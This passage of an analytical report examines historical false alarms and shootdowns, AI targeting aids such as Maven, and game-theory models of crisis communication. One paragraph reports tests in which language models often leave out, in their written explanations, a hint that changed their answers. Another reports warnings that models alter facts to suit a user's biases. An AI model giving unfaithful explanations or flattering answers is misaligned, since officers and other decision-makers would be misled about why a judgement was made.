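On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Advance notice had been given, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The rocket was much bigger than Norway's earlier research rockets and about the size of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, according to the Nuclear Museum's website. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Russian radar detected it and computers identified it as a combat missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase, according to Russia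 Matters' *This Week in History* (2020).

The scientists had arranged for neighbouring countries to be notified on 21 December, five weeks before the launch. According to the Nuclear Museum, the notice never reached Russian officials. EUCOM, the US military command in Europe, says that Russia knew about the launch but that nobody told the radar technicians. The notice also gave only a launch window of nearly four weeks. A second message on the day, with the launch time and direction, would have let the radar crews compare it with what they saw on their screens.

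Sources disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake. A former CIA official called the launch the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. According to EUCOM's summary, however, Russian observers quickly saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and Yeltsin is generally thought to have concluded that there was no basis for an attack. The Independent found many flaws in the Kremlin's version. Russian officials had described the rocket as small, stealthy and hard to detect, but it weighed about six tonnes and carried many transmitters.

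### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, a network of radars and computers, recorded essentially correct data. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the airliner climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. But crew members reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although none of the recorders had picked up that code, and told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft was descending.

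Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry placed most of the blame on the crew, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings. The defence secretary approved the report and withdrew an administrative censure resulting from it, according to the memoranda published with Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

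Aegis nevertheless made the mistake easier. It first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending toward a carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. This is a minor source, but its account would explain how the crew could report a descent while its own radar showed the airliner climbing.

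The Vincennes broadcast several radio warnings, but the airliner did not answer. Some went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The pilot was also busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers, and may not have realised that the other warnings were for him. The crew of the Vincennes already believed they were tracking a fighter, and his silence did not change that belief. With a link to the controllers at Bandar Abbas, the crew could have identified the aircraft in seconds. But the controllers worked for Iran, whose boats the Vincennes was shooting at, so Rogers might not have believed them.

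The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares it with Fogarty's findings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. If Washington had used a hotline to explain the shootdown to Tehran that day, it would probably have passed on these errors in good faith, and Iranian controllers could have shown they were false.

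### Patriot batteries in 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy fighter in early April. The Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, which would mean that two of the 11 targets they destroyed were friendly.

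SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise".

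The cause of the Tornado's loss is less certain. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* cites a British finding that the aircraft's identification signal had malfunctioned. It also cites an unofficial account that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an Iraqi missile. Both could be true, since a working signal might have corrected the mistake.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had roughly a minute, too little time for a call through two headquarters, even though the British and American forces were allies with shared plans. The identification signal was supposed to identify the aircraft automatically, and when it failed, the crew had no equally quick way to check. The same could happen to a drone whose lost-link code does not transmit. Software that treats a missing signal as evidence of hostility will sometimes classify an aircraft as an enemy because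 its transmitter is broken.

In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the F-16 attacked the radar. Of these cases, this one is most like the invented encounter between A and B, because each side's equipment gave it a reason to treat the other as hostile. No one died, and because both units were American, neither had any reason to retaliate once it knew who the other was.

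### India's accidental missile launch

On 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. India's air force later told a court that a convoy commander had not made sure the missiles' combat connectors were unplugged before the launcher moved, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. The air force dismissed three officers (Kadidal 2022). The missile appears to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not stop it after launch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*.

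A missile flying at nearly three times the speed of sound covers 124 kilometres in about two and a half minutes. India could hardly have warned Pakistan in time to affect what Pakistani crews did while the missile was in the air. A call just after impact would have been useful, because India could have explained that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming.

It is unclear whether India made that call. Businessworld's *Commanding Officer, Others To Blame For Accidentally Firing BrahMos Missile Into Pakistan* says that India immediately informed Pakistan over a military hotline and that this contained the damage. But Pakistan lodged a protest the next day, and India acknowledged the launch publicly only on 11 March. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, later argued that India needs to use its existing channels quickly after such accidents, which suggests it thought India had not. Pakistan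 could have received a private call and still protested in public, but these facts make it doubtful that it received a full explanation on the first day.

Pakistan did not fire back, and CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, writes that both governments projected calm. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that an Indian government lawyer later said in court that the accident could have led to war. The lawyer was opposing one of the dismissed officers and had a reason to stress the danger. The missile landed in peacetime and killed no one. The same accident would have been much harder to explain in May 2025, when both countries were attacking air bases.

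### The cases compared

| Case | Machine's output | Time | What people did | Contact with the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | A realistic mass attack | 6 to 8 minutes until NORAD ruled it out | Checked the sensors; launched fighters | Hotline open; a call could have explained the American alert |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Random numbers of missiles | Doubts within minutes; a 33-minute alert | Started bomber engines | Same as in 1979 |
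| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Five launches | Under 5 minutes | Petrov reported a false alarm | Hotline open; a denial would have carried little weight |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A combat missile | Minutes | Alerted Yeltsin; tracked the rocket | Notice sent; delivery to radar crews would have helped |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Mostly correct data on an airliner | About 7 minutes | Misread the data and fired | Radio warnings failed; contact with the pilot or controllers could have helped |
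| Patriots, 2003 | Allied aircraft as threats | About 1 minute for the Tornado | Fired | Allies in contact, but too little time for a call |
| Indian missile, 2022 | No known warning output | 2 to 3 minutes over Pakistan | Pakistan protested and held fire | Hotline available; prompt use disputed |

A call would have helped most where the other side could supply a fact that the listener could check, such as an airliner's identity or a rocket's launch time, and least where it could only deny an attack. Several initial explanations were wrong or incomplete. Crowe misdescribed the airliner's flight, and India first blamed a technical malfunction and then human error. A government that wants to send an incident notification quickly would therefore do better to report what it has observed and what its forces are doing, and leave the cause for a later message.

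### Whether human judgement prevented disaster

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had produced false information during the NORAD alarms, that people had evaluated it correctly, and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, said in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

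The Vincennes case shows that people do not always correct machines, since the ship's crew replaced mostly correct data with a false account. The crew of the Sides, who were not fighting the gunboats, classed the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The two crews' situations differed more than their data did. Rogers believed that a fighter was coming to join a battle already under way, and thought he could lose his ship if he waited. Officers at SAC, by contrast, could take precautions they could reverse, by starting the bombers' engines and then shutting them down.

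Experience also helped the American officers. In 1979 they held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and in the first half of 1980 they held another 69. None of the detections turned out to be an attack, which gave the officers good reason to doubt the next warning. Brown worried that the same experience could lead them to ignore a real one. Petrov's assumption that nobody starts a war with five missiles led him to the right answer, but it would also have led him to dismiss a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership.

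The false alarms also differed in how easy they were to recognize. In June 1980 the numbers looked like nonsense. In November 1979 NORAD's display showed a realistic attack, and the staff needed separate satellite and radar data to tell that it was false. A modern decision aid that combines many sensors is more likely to produce the 1979 kind of error, a coherent but false picture. Officers who see only the combined picture also lose the separate data that exposed that error. After the 1980 alarms, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's output with direct sensor data under most conditions. Commanders who use AI could keep at least one sensor feed outside the system so that they can make the same comparison.

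People also caused much of the trouble. Someone failed to pass on Norway's notice, and India's officers left the missiles connected. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for its tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. It can also be convenient to blame human error. Petrov believed investigators tried to blame him because they did not want to admit the satellites had gone into service with flaws. Blaming the Vincennes crew likewise protected the reputation of Aegis, although the recorded data give much stronger grounds for blaming them.

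### How far these cases apply to AI

The warning systems of the 1970s and 1980s were mostly rule-based. Investigators could trace the errors of June 1980 to one circuit, and NORAD could change the message format so that a stray digit no longer looked like an attack. A trained model may have no single faulty part, and correcting how it handles one kind of input can change how it handles others. But older systems were not always easy to explain either, as investigators could not reproduce the fault of November 1979.

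Automation bias also can't be measured from these cases, because nobody recorded how often crews accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. NORAD did not log its equipment faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that false data went out two or three times a year.

Counting successes and failures would be misleading. Few people would have survived to study a false alarm that started a nuclear war, so every nuclear warning on the list ended peacefully. Mistaken shootdowns become public because people die, while a crew that correctly holds its fire usually leaves nothing to investigate. The record may therefore overstate how reliable people are in warning centres and understate how reliable they are at weapons consoles. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was more pessimistic about the same alarms. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued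 that a false warning could have ended much worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The 1983 alarm did come at a tense time, but one case is weak evidence of how often officers would respond as Petrov did.

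## AI decision aids in service: speed, scale and explanation

The software that US headquarters now use to find targets learns from examples, unlike the mostly rule-based systems behind the false alarms and shootdowns. The main system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. The data-analysis company Palantir builds most of it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

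### How Maven works

The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models detect possible targets in satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each one. The software combines these detections with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources. When a user selects a target, another algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. The user validates the labels and orders the strike.

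Several groups of staff at CENTCOM share the work of targeting, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. Intelligence officers keep a database of thousands of potential targets and a list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A specialist matches weapons to targets, planners assemble these matches into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders, typically for two days ahead.

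Maven has included language models since late 2024. Officers can now ask for target lists sorted by type or importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, after a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. That use matters most for hotlines, because ministers call to explain intent.

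Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over contract terms. Officers who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong will have to learn where its replacement does.

### Planning tools and agents

In a series of 2025 experiments called DASH, the US Air Force tested software that writes battle plans. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the software's attack plans in the second experiment would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so they were harder for a reviewer to catch. An official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rated the software as accurate as people. Both accounts can be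 right, since human staff also write plans that fail.

Results improved in the third experiment, where the best system produced valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best of several systems with typical human performance. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand. The result does not show whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

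In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". Commanders still choose the targets, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists "predictive targeting" among Agent Network's uses. The Pacific and European commands, which would face Chinese or Russian forces in a crisis, are partners in the project. An unnamed Pentagon official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) said keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

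### Speed and volume

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

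These totals do not show how long anyone took to decide. Since CENTCOM prepares its target database in advance, officers may have approved many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. The number of reviewers is also secret. If ten officers each spend 12 hours a day reviewing 400 targets between them, each target gets 18 minutes of one officer's attention. With two officers, it gets less than four. In a statement quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. He also said that humans make the final decisions, but gave no figure for how long those decisions take.

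It is also unclear how much of the pace came from AI. CSIS describes the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Cooper called the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which would mean that planners then managed about half as much without machine learning.

Officials, reporters and Palantir have also offered comparisons with older methods.

| Task | Older method | With the software | Source of the figure |
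|---|---|---|---|
| Running a targeting cell | More than 2,000 people in Iraq, 2003 | About 20 people in exercises, 2023–24 | CSET |
| Writing attack plans | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds | Air Force general, in Breaking Defense |
| Writing battle plans | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Air Force, in Henley |
| Processing targets | Fewer than 100 a day | 5,000 a day | Washington Post, relayed by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw |
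| Preparing 1,000 targets | 50 to 100 analysts for six months | One person for two weeks | Palantir executive, in Rudaw |

The Air Force figures are the most useful because people and software worked on the same kind of task at about the same time. The staffing comparison is between an exercise and a real war. The figure of 5,000 counts targets processed rather than struck, and an anonymous official's estimate in Manson's book does little to confirm it. The official said computer vision increased speed tenfold and language models increased it another fivefold, which would turn 100 targets a day into exactly 5,000, so the two figures may share an origin. Palantir's claim is about its own product.

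The Army corps that ran the exercises also aims to make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### China, Ukraine and Iran

China's plans are easier to document than its working systems. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of purchasing requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting. In a January 2026 request, the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could work with the Chinese language models Qwen and DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). These requests do not show what the PLA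 has put into service, and there are no public figures for Chinese speed or volume comparable to the American ones.

The PLA's official position is that the commander decides. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles affirming this in the PLA's newspaper in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of the rise is explained by the newspaper's coverage of AI, which grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Some officers would delegate more to AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads an army engineering university, wrote in 2026 that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

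Faster software may not make the PLA as a whole much faster. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) argues that the PLA could struggle to identify and engage targets it had not planned for, and that sharing command between an officer and a political commissar could slow its responses. Lim adds that the investigation of two top generals in January 2026 left the post of joint staff chief vacant. Even if a decision aid prepares options in seconds, the PLA still needs a senior officer with the authority to choose one or to answer a rival's call.

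In Ukraine, AI mostly works closer to the front. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Avengers, a system built by Ukraine's defence ministry, was spotting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras, or one every 50 seconds. The figure is the ministry's own, with no count of duplicates or mistakes. Avengers detects the equipment, and commanders decide what to attack. If jamming cuts the radio link, software on some Ukrainian drones keeps them on course toward a target the pilot has already chosen. Hvylya reports that the US military first deployed Maven in support of Ukraine in 2022.

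Iran has reportedly used AI for targeting too, though a more primitive, open-source version, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

### Which decisions leave time for a call

Even a staffed channel like the Moscow link takes minutes to use, so it cannot affect a drone in its last seconds of flight or a crew facing a missile a minute away. Decisions that fast depend on signals or rules the two sides agreed in advance.

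Planned strikes leave much more time. The US military takes 72 hours to plan a day's air operations, just enough to arrange a call on the US-China defence link, which requires 48 hours' notice. CSET proposes using AI to revisit that timeline. If planners cut it to 24 hours, a call requested at the start of planning would take place a day after the aircraft had flown. A deconfliction line with officers always on duty would still work.

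The number of notices could overload even that line. At five minutes per notice, one telephone can handle 288 a day, fewer than the number of targets US forces struck on a typical day in Iran. Covering the first day's strikes would have required four telephones. The United States did not want to warn Iran about each target, but it would face this problem if it had to share the airspace with a third country, as it did with Russia in Syria.

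Political decisions usually take hours or days, and the software influences them through the briefing. Qi Haotian similarly argues that the difficulty in nuclear strategy goes beyond who controls the nuclear button, because AI enters at many points in a large system of people and machines. Qi's contribution appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

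Suppose an analyst in country A asks a language model to summarise two weeks of country B's troop movements, and the model describes them as preparation for an attack. Three levels of staff shorten the summary, and A's defence minister reads one line: "B is probably preparing to attack." When B's minister calls to explain that the troops are on exercise, A's minister has plenty of time to listen, but may not know that the line began as a model's interpretation. If a note said so, A's minister could ask an analyst to read the original reports before replying.

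### What an operator can see

An officer using Maven can often check what the software has detected, because the yellow box appears on the video and the officer can switch to another sensor without leaving the map. The ranking of strike options is also fairly easy to check, because time, distance and fuel are ordinary quantities. It is harder to find out why the model labeled something a missile launcher, because the box doesn't show which features of the image led to that label. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that methods for tracing the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

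For a judgement about intent, the officer may have a confidence score, an explanation written by a language model and the reports that went into it, but there is no video to look at.

### Scores outside training conditions

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 objects that a calibrated system labels "launcher" with a score of 0.9, about 90 are launchers. Developers can compare the scores with the system's accuracy on examples with known answers and adjust them to match, but the adjustment is reliable only while conditions stay similar. Google researchers tested this in 2019 by blurring and distorting images by increasing amounts. As the images got worse, the classifiers' accuracy fell and their scores became less well calibrated, including scores adjusted on clean images.

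The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental program for recognising missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that it did well on images from the angle it had trained on. On images from a different angle, he said, it was right about 25% of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at about 90%. Maven also had trouble with unfamiliar conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven has probably improved since, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures for the version it used against Iran.

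Conditions in a crisis are likely to differ from those in the training data, because forces disperse, switch on unusual equipment and move in ways they avoid in peacetime. Engineers cannot readjust the scores during the crisis, because they would need to know which of the other side's movements were preparations for an attack.

### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Researchers test whether a model explains its answers honestly by slipping a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint evidently influenced it, and an honest explanation should say so. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages don't describe current systems, but Maven has used Claude models and the PLA has sought DeepSeek models.

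An unfaithful explanation could mislead both sides of a call. Suppose A's software attributes its score for B's drone to the missing identification signal, and B explains why the signal failed. If the score really depended on the drone's speed, B has addressed the wrong point, and A's officer may wrongly consider the matter settled. The officer could check by running the software again as if the signal had been present. If the score stays at 0.87, the missing signal was not the main reason. A fast system could run this test in seconds, while the call is still going on.

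A model's output may also lean toward what the user wants to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA's newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit the user's biases. A commander who asks a model for signs that B is about to attack will probably get a list of them. Having an analyst ask for signs of an exercise in the same data would at least show how much the answer depends on the question.

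### Whether AI buys time

Supporters of decision aids argue that they give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the time spent on collection, the time left for analysis in each hour would rise from less than two minutes to about half an hour. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian officer who took part in DASH, said that AI could free up time for the human aspects of warfare. CSET argues that headquarters can work faster while keeping both quality and human judgement.

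This is a strong argument when leaders are waiting for information. But commanders may use the saved half hour to act sooner, as their stated aims suggest. Cooper wants decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Army leaders speak of human decisions at machine speed. This is a reasonable goal in a war, but in a crisis that neither side wants, a commander would need orders to use some of the saved time to contact the other side.

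Evidence on whether AI reduces errors is mixed. The DASH results suggest that it does, at least for planning in a simulation. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. The rise could have other causes, such as changes in the number or kind of strikes.

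On the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding that US intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted from military use, and that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not the new technology. Better image recognition might not have helped, because the software could have located the building correctly and still had an outdated description of it. Faster targeting leaves people less time to notice such an error.

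Experience may improve how people use AI decision aids. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people trust a new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later, after it has improved. It also says that leaders who are aware of the risks could become more cautious about where they use AI. But about half of Maven's users have joined since January 2026, so they have had less than a year to learn when the system is likely to be wrong.

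## What theory says about messages, trust and time

When B's minister calls to say that no attack is under way, A's minister has to weigh that statement against a software warning. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much weight each deserves. It also helps explain why a true message can fail to reassure, and what kind of message would be more reassuring. Most of the relevant work is decades older than AI decision aids, and its models leave out a great deal.

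### Why a denial carries little weight

Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why governments that understand this still go to war. In one of his examples, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

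The two governments could clear up this disagreement by sharing what they know about their forces and plans, but Fearon argues that they often have reasons to mislead each other. A government may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions, or hide its plans because revealing them would spoil a first strike. In his model, one state announces what it would fight for, and the other then decides how much to demand. If a tough announcement reduced the demand, every state would make one, even if it were bluffing. The other state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and does not change its demand.

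Fearon's model deals mainly with states that want to look strong, whereas a state preparing a surprise attack wants to look harmless. The same reasoning applies, because an attacker would also deny planning an attack. Fearon cites such a case from the historian Luigi Albertini, who wrote that on 27 July 1914 the German chancellor was trying to convince the British foreign secretary that Germany wanted to avert a war, so that Britain would stay neutral if one came. Germany declared war on Russia five days later.

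### What words can convey when interests partly overlap

Rivals usually want some of the same things, such as avoiding collisions. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists call cheap talk, in which a sender knows something that the receiver does not, and sending a message does not itself help or harm either side. They proved that the sender will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof of the main theorem and confirmed the result.

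Suppose B is holding a live-fire exercise and only B knows how far the danger extends. For all A knows, any distance from 0 to 100 kilometres is equally likely. A wants to keep its ships exactly as far away as the danger extends, but B wants them 10 kilometres further out so that they can't watch. B can't credibly give a precise figure, because B would add 10 kilometres, A would learn to subtract 10, and B would then add 20.

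B can still credibly say "small" if the distance is under 30 kilometres and "large" if it is more. A then picks the middle of the range, keeping 15 kilometres away after "small" and 65 after "large". If the true distance is exactly 30, B would like A to be 40 kilometres away. Both results are 25 kilometres from that, so B has no reason to prefer either word. B does better with "small" for anything shorter and "large" for anything longer, so it tells the truth, though vaguely. If B wanted only 2 extra kilometres, it could credibly use up to five different words. If it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would help A.

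Headquarters that share a deconfliction line have partly shared interests. Each may want more room than it needs, as the Russians did on the American side of the Euphrates, but neither wants a collision, so their messages can be useful without much trust. An attacker, by contrast, wants the other side to relax however great the danger is. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when interests are directly opposed, talking leaves both sides no better or worse off than meaningless noise would.

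### An alarm, a denial and a recall

The numbers in the next example are also illustrative. In 100 of 100,000 similar situations, B is about to attack, so the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 before A hears any alarm. A's detector catches 95% of attacks, or 95 of the 100. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the 99,900 harmless cases, or 999. Of the 1,094 alarms in total, 95 are real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 8.7%.

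B now denies that it is attacking. Suppose 99% of innocent rivals would deny it after an alarm, and 90% of attackers would too. That leaves 85.5 attacks and about 989 harmless cases, so the chance of attack falls only to 8.0%. Most of these denials are true, but they hardly change what A should believe, because attackers make them almost as often as innocent rivals do.

Suppose instead that B turns its aircraft back and A sees this on its own radar. If 80% of innocent rivals but only 5% of attackers would turn back, 4.75 attacks and about 799 harmless cases remain. The chance of attack falls to about 0.6%.

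| What A has observed | Attacks | Harmless cases | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| An alarm | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| An alarm, then a denial | 85.5 | 989 | 8.0% |
| An alarm, then a recall | 4.75 | 799 | 0.6% |
| An alarm, but no denial | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| An alarm, but no recall | 90.25 | 200 | 31% |

Each reply multiplies the odds of an attack by the share of attackers who would send it, divided by the share of innocent rivals who would. The denial would come from 90% of attackers and 99% of innocent rivals, so it multiplies the odds by about 0.91. The recall would come from 5% of attackers and 80% of innocent rivals, so it multiplies the odds by one sixteenth.

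The last two rows are less intuitive. A denial reassures very little, but its absence is alarming if innocent rivals nearly always issue one. This would not apply to a government that often leaves calls unanswered for political reasons, as China has done. If half of innocent rivals and half of attackers stayed silent, the chance would remain at 8.7% after a silence. The last row works against B in the invented encounter, because B can't recall a drone whose control link has failed. A would need to know about the failed link to avoid reading too much into the drone's course.

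A recall is persuasive because an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by ordering one, whereas a rival with no plan to attack would lose only a flight. But a signal doesn't reassure just because the sender loses something by it. The political scientist Slantchev writes that states make signals credible by using up resources they can't recover or by tying their own hands so that backing down becomes harder. Both show a willingness to fight. To reassure A, B has to give up something it would need for an attack. If attackers had decoy aircraft to spare and 40% of attackers would stage a recall, the chance of attack after a recall would be about 4.5%, more than seven times as high as it would be without spare decoys.

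Other kinds of evidence fall between a bare denial and a recall. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and statements the listener can verify at the other. B might, for example, send video of its aircraft parked on a runway. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns that disinformation and synthetic media could undermine crisis communication. The easier such video is to fake, the closer it comes to cheap talk. A recall is harder to fake because A can see the aircraft turn round on its own radar.

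### When the difference matters

Whether A should act differently at 8.0% than at 0.6% depends on what it risks by waiting. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives a simple way to calculate this. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If p is the chance that B will attack, waiting is worth (1 − p) − ph to A and attacking is worth (1 − p)h, so waiting is better as long as p is less than 1 − h.

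If striking first is worth half as much to A as peace, A should wait unless the chance of being attacked is above 50%, and neither the alarm nor the denial changes that decision. If striking first is worth 95% as much as peace, the threshold is 5%, so A would attack after the denial and wait after the recall. Real commanders have other options, such as moving away or consulting another sensor, so the 5% threshold should not be treated as a rule for starting a war. But the calculation shows why the same call might be enough in one crisis and fail in another where striking first is worth more.

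### What opacity adds

The example assumed that A knew how often its detector was wrong. With an opaque system in an unfamiliar crisis, A may have only the error rates from testing. An alarm looks the same on the screen whether the true false alarm rate is 0.1% or 10%, but it means a 49% chance of attack in the first case and less than 1% in the second.

A's uncertainty about the false alarm rate also affects how it should respond to B. The recall still divides the odds of attack by sixteen, but A doesn't know what the odds were before it. At the lower false alarm rate, the chance of attack after a recall is 5.6%, which is above the 5% threshold, whereas at the higher rate even a bare denial would leave the chance below 1%.

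A can average over the possible false alarm rates. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is 3.7%, and an alarm means about a 2.5% chance of attack. This is the right method, but the answer depends on which rates A's officers consider plausible, and during a crisis they have little evidence to guide that choice. B has even less chance of guessing how much reassurance they need.

Repeated alarms cause a similar difficulty. A second alarm would raise the estimated chance of attack from 8.7% to 90% if the two detectors fail independently, but would leave it at 8.7% if it only repeats the first one's mistake. Officers who can't tell why a system raised an alarm may not know which case applies.

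Opacity also makes it harder for B to choose a useful signal. If A's software is reacting to submarine movements that its officers haven't noticed, B may recall bombers that an attacker could easily do without. A would then be wrong to assume that only 5% of attackers would recall them. It would help if A could at least tell B which forces worried it.

### Two systems that react to each other

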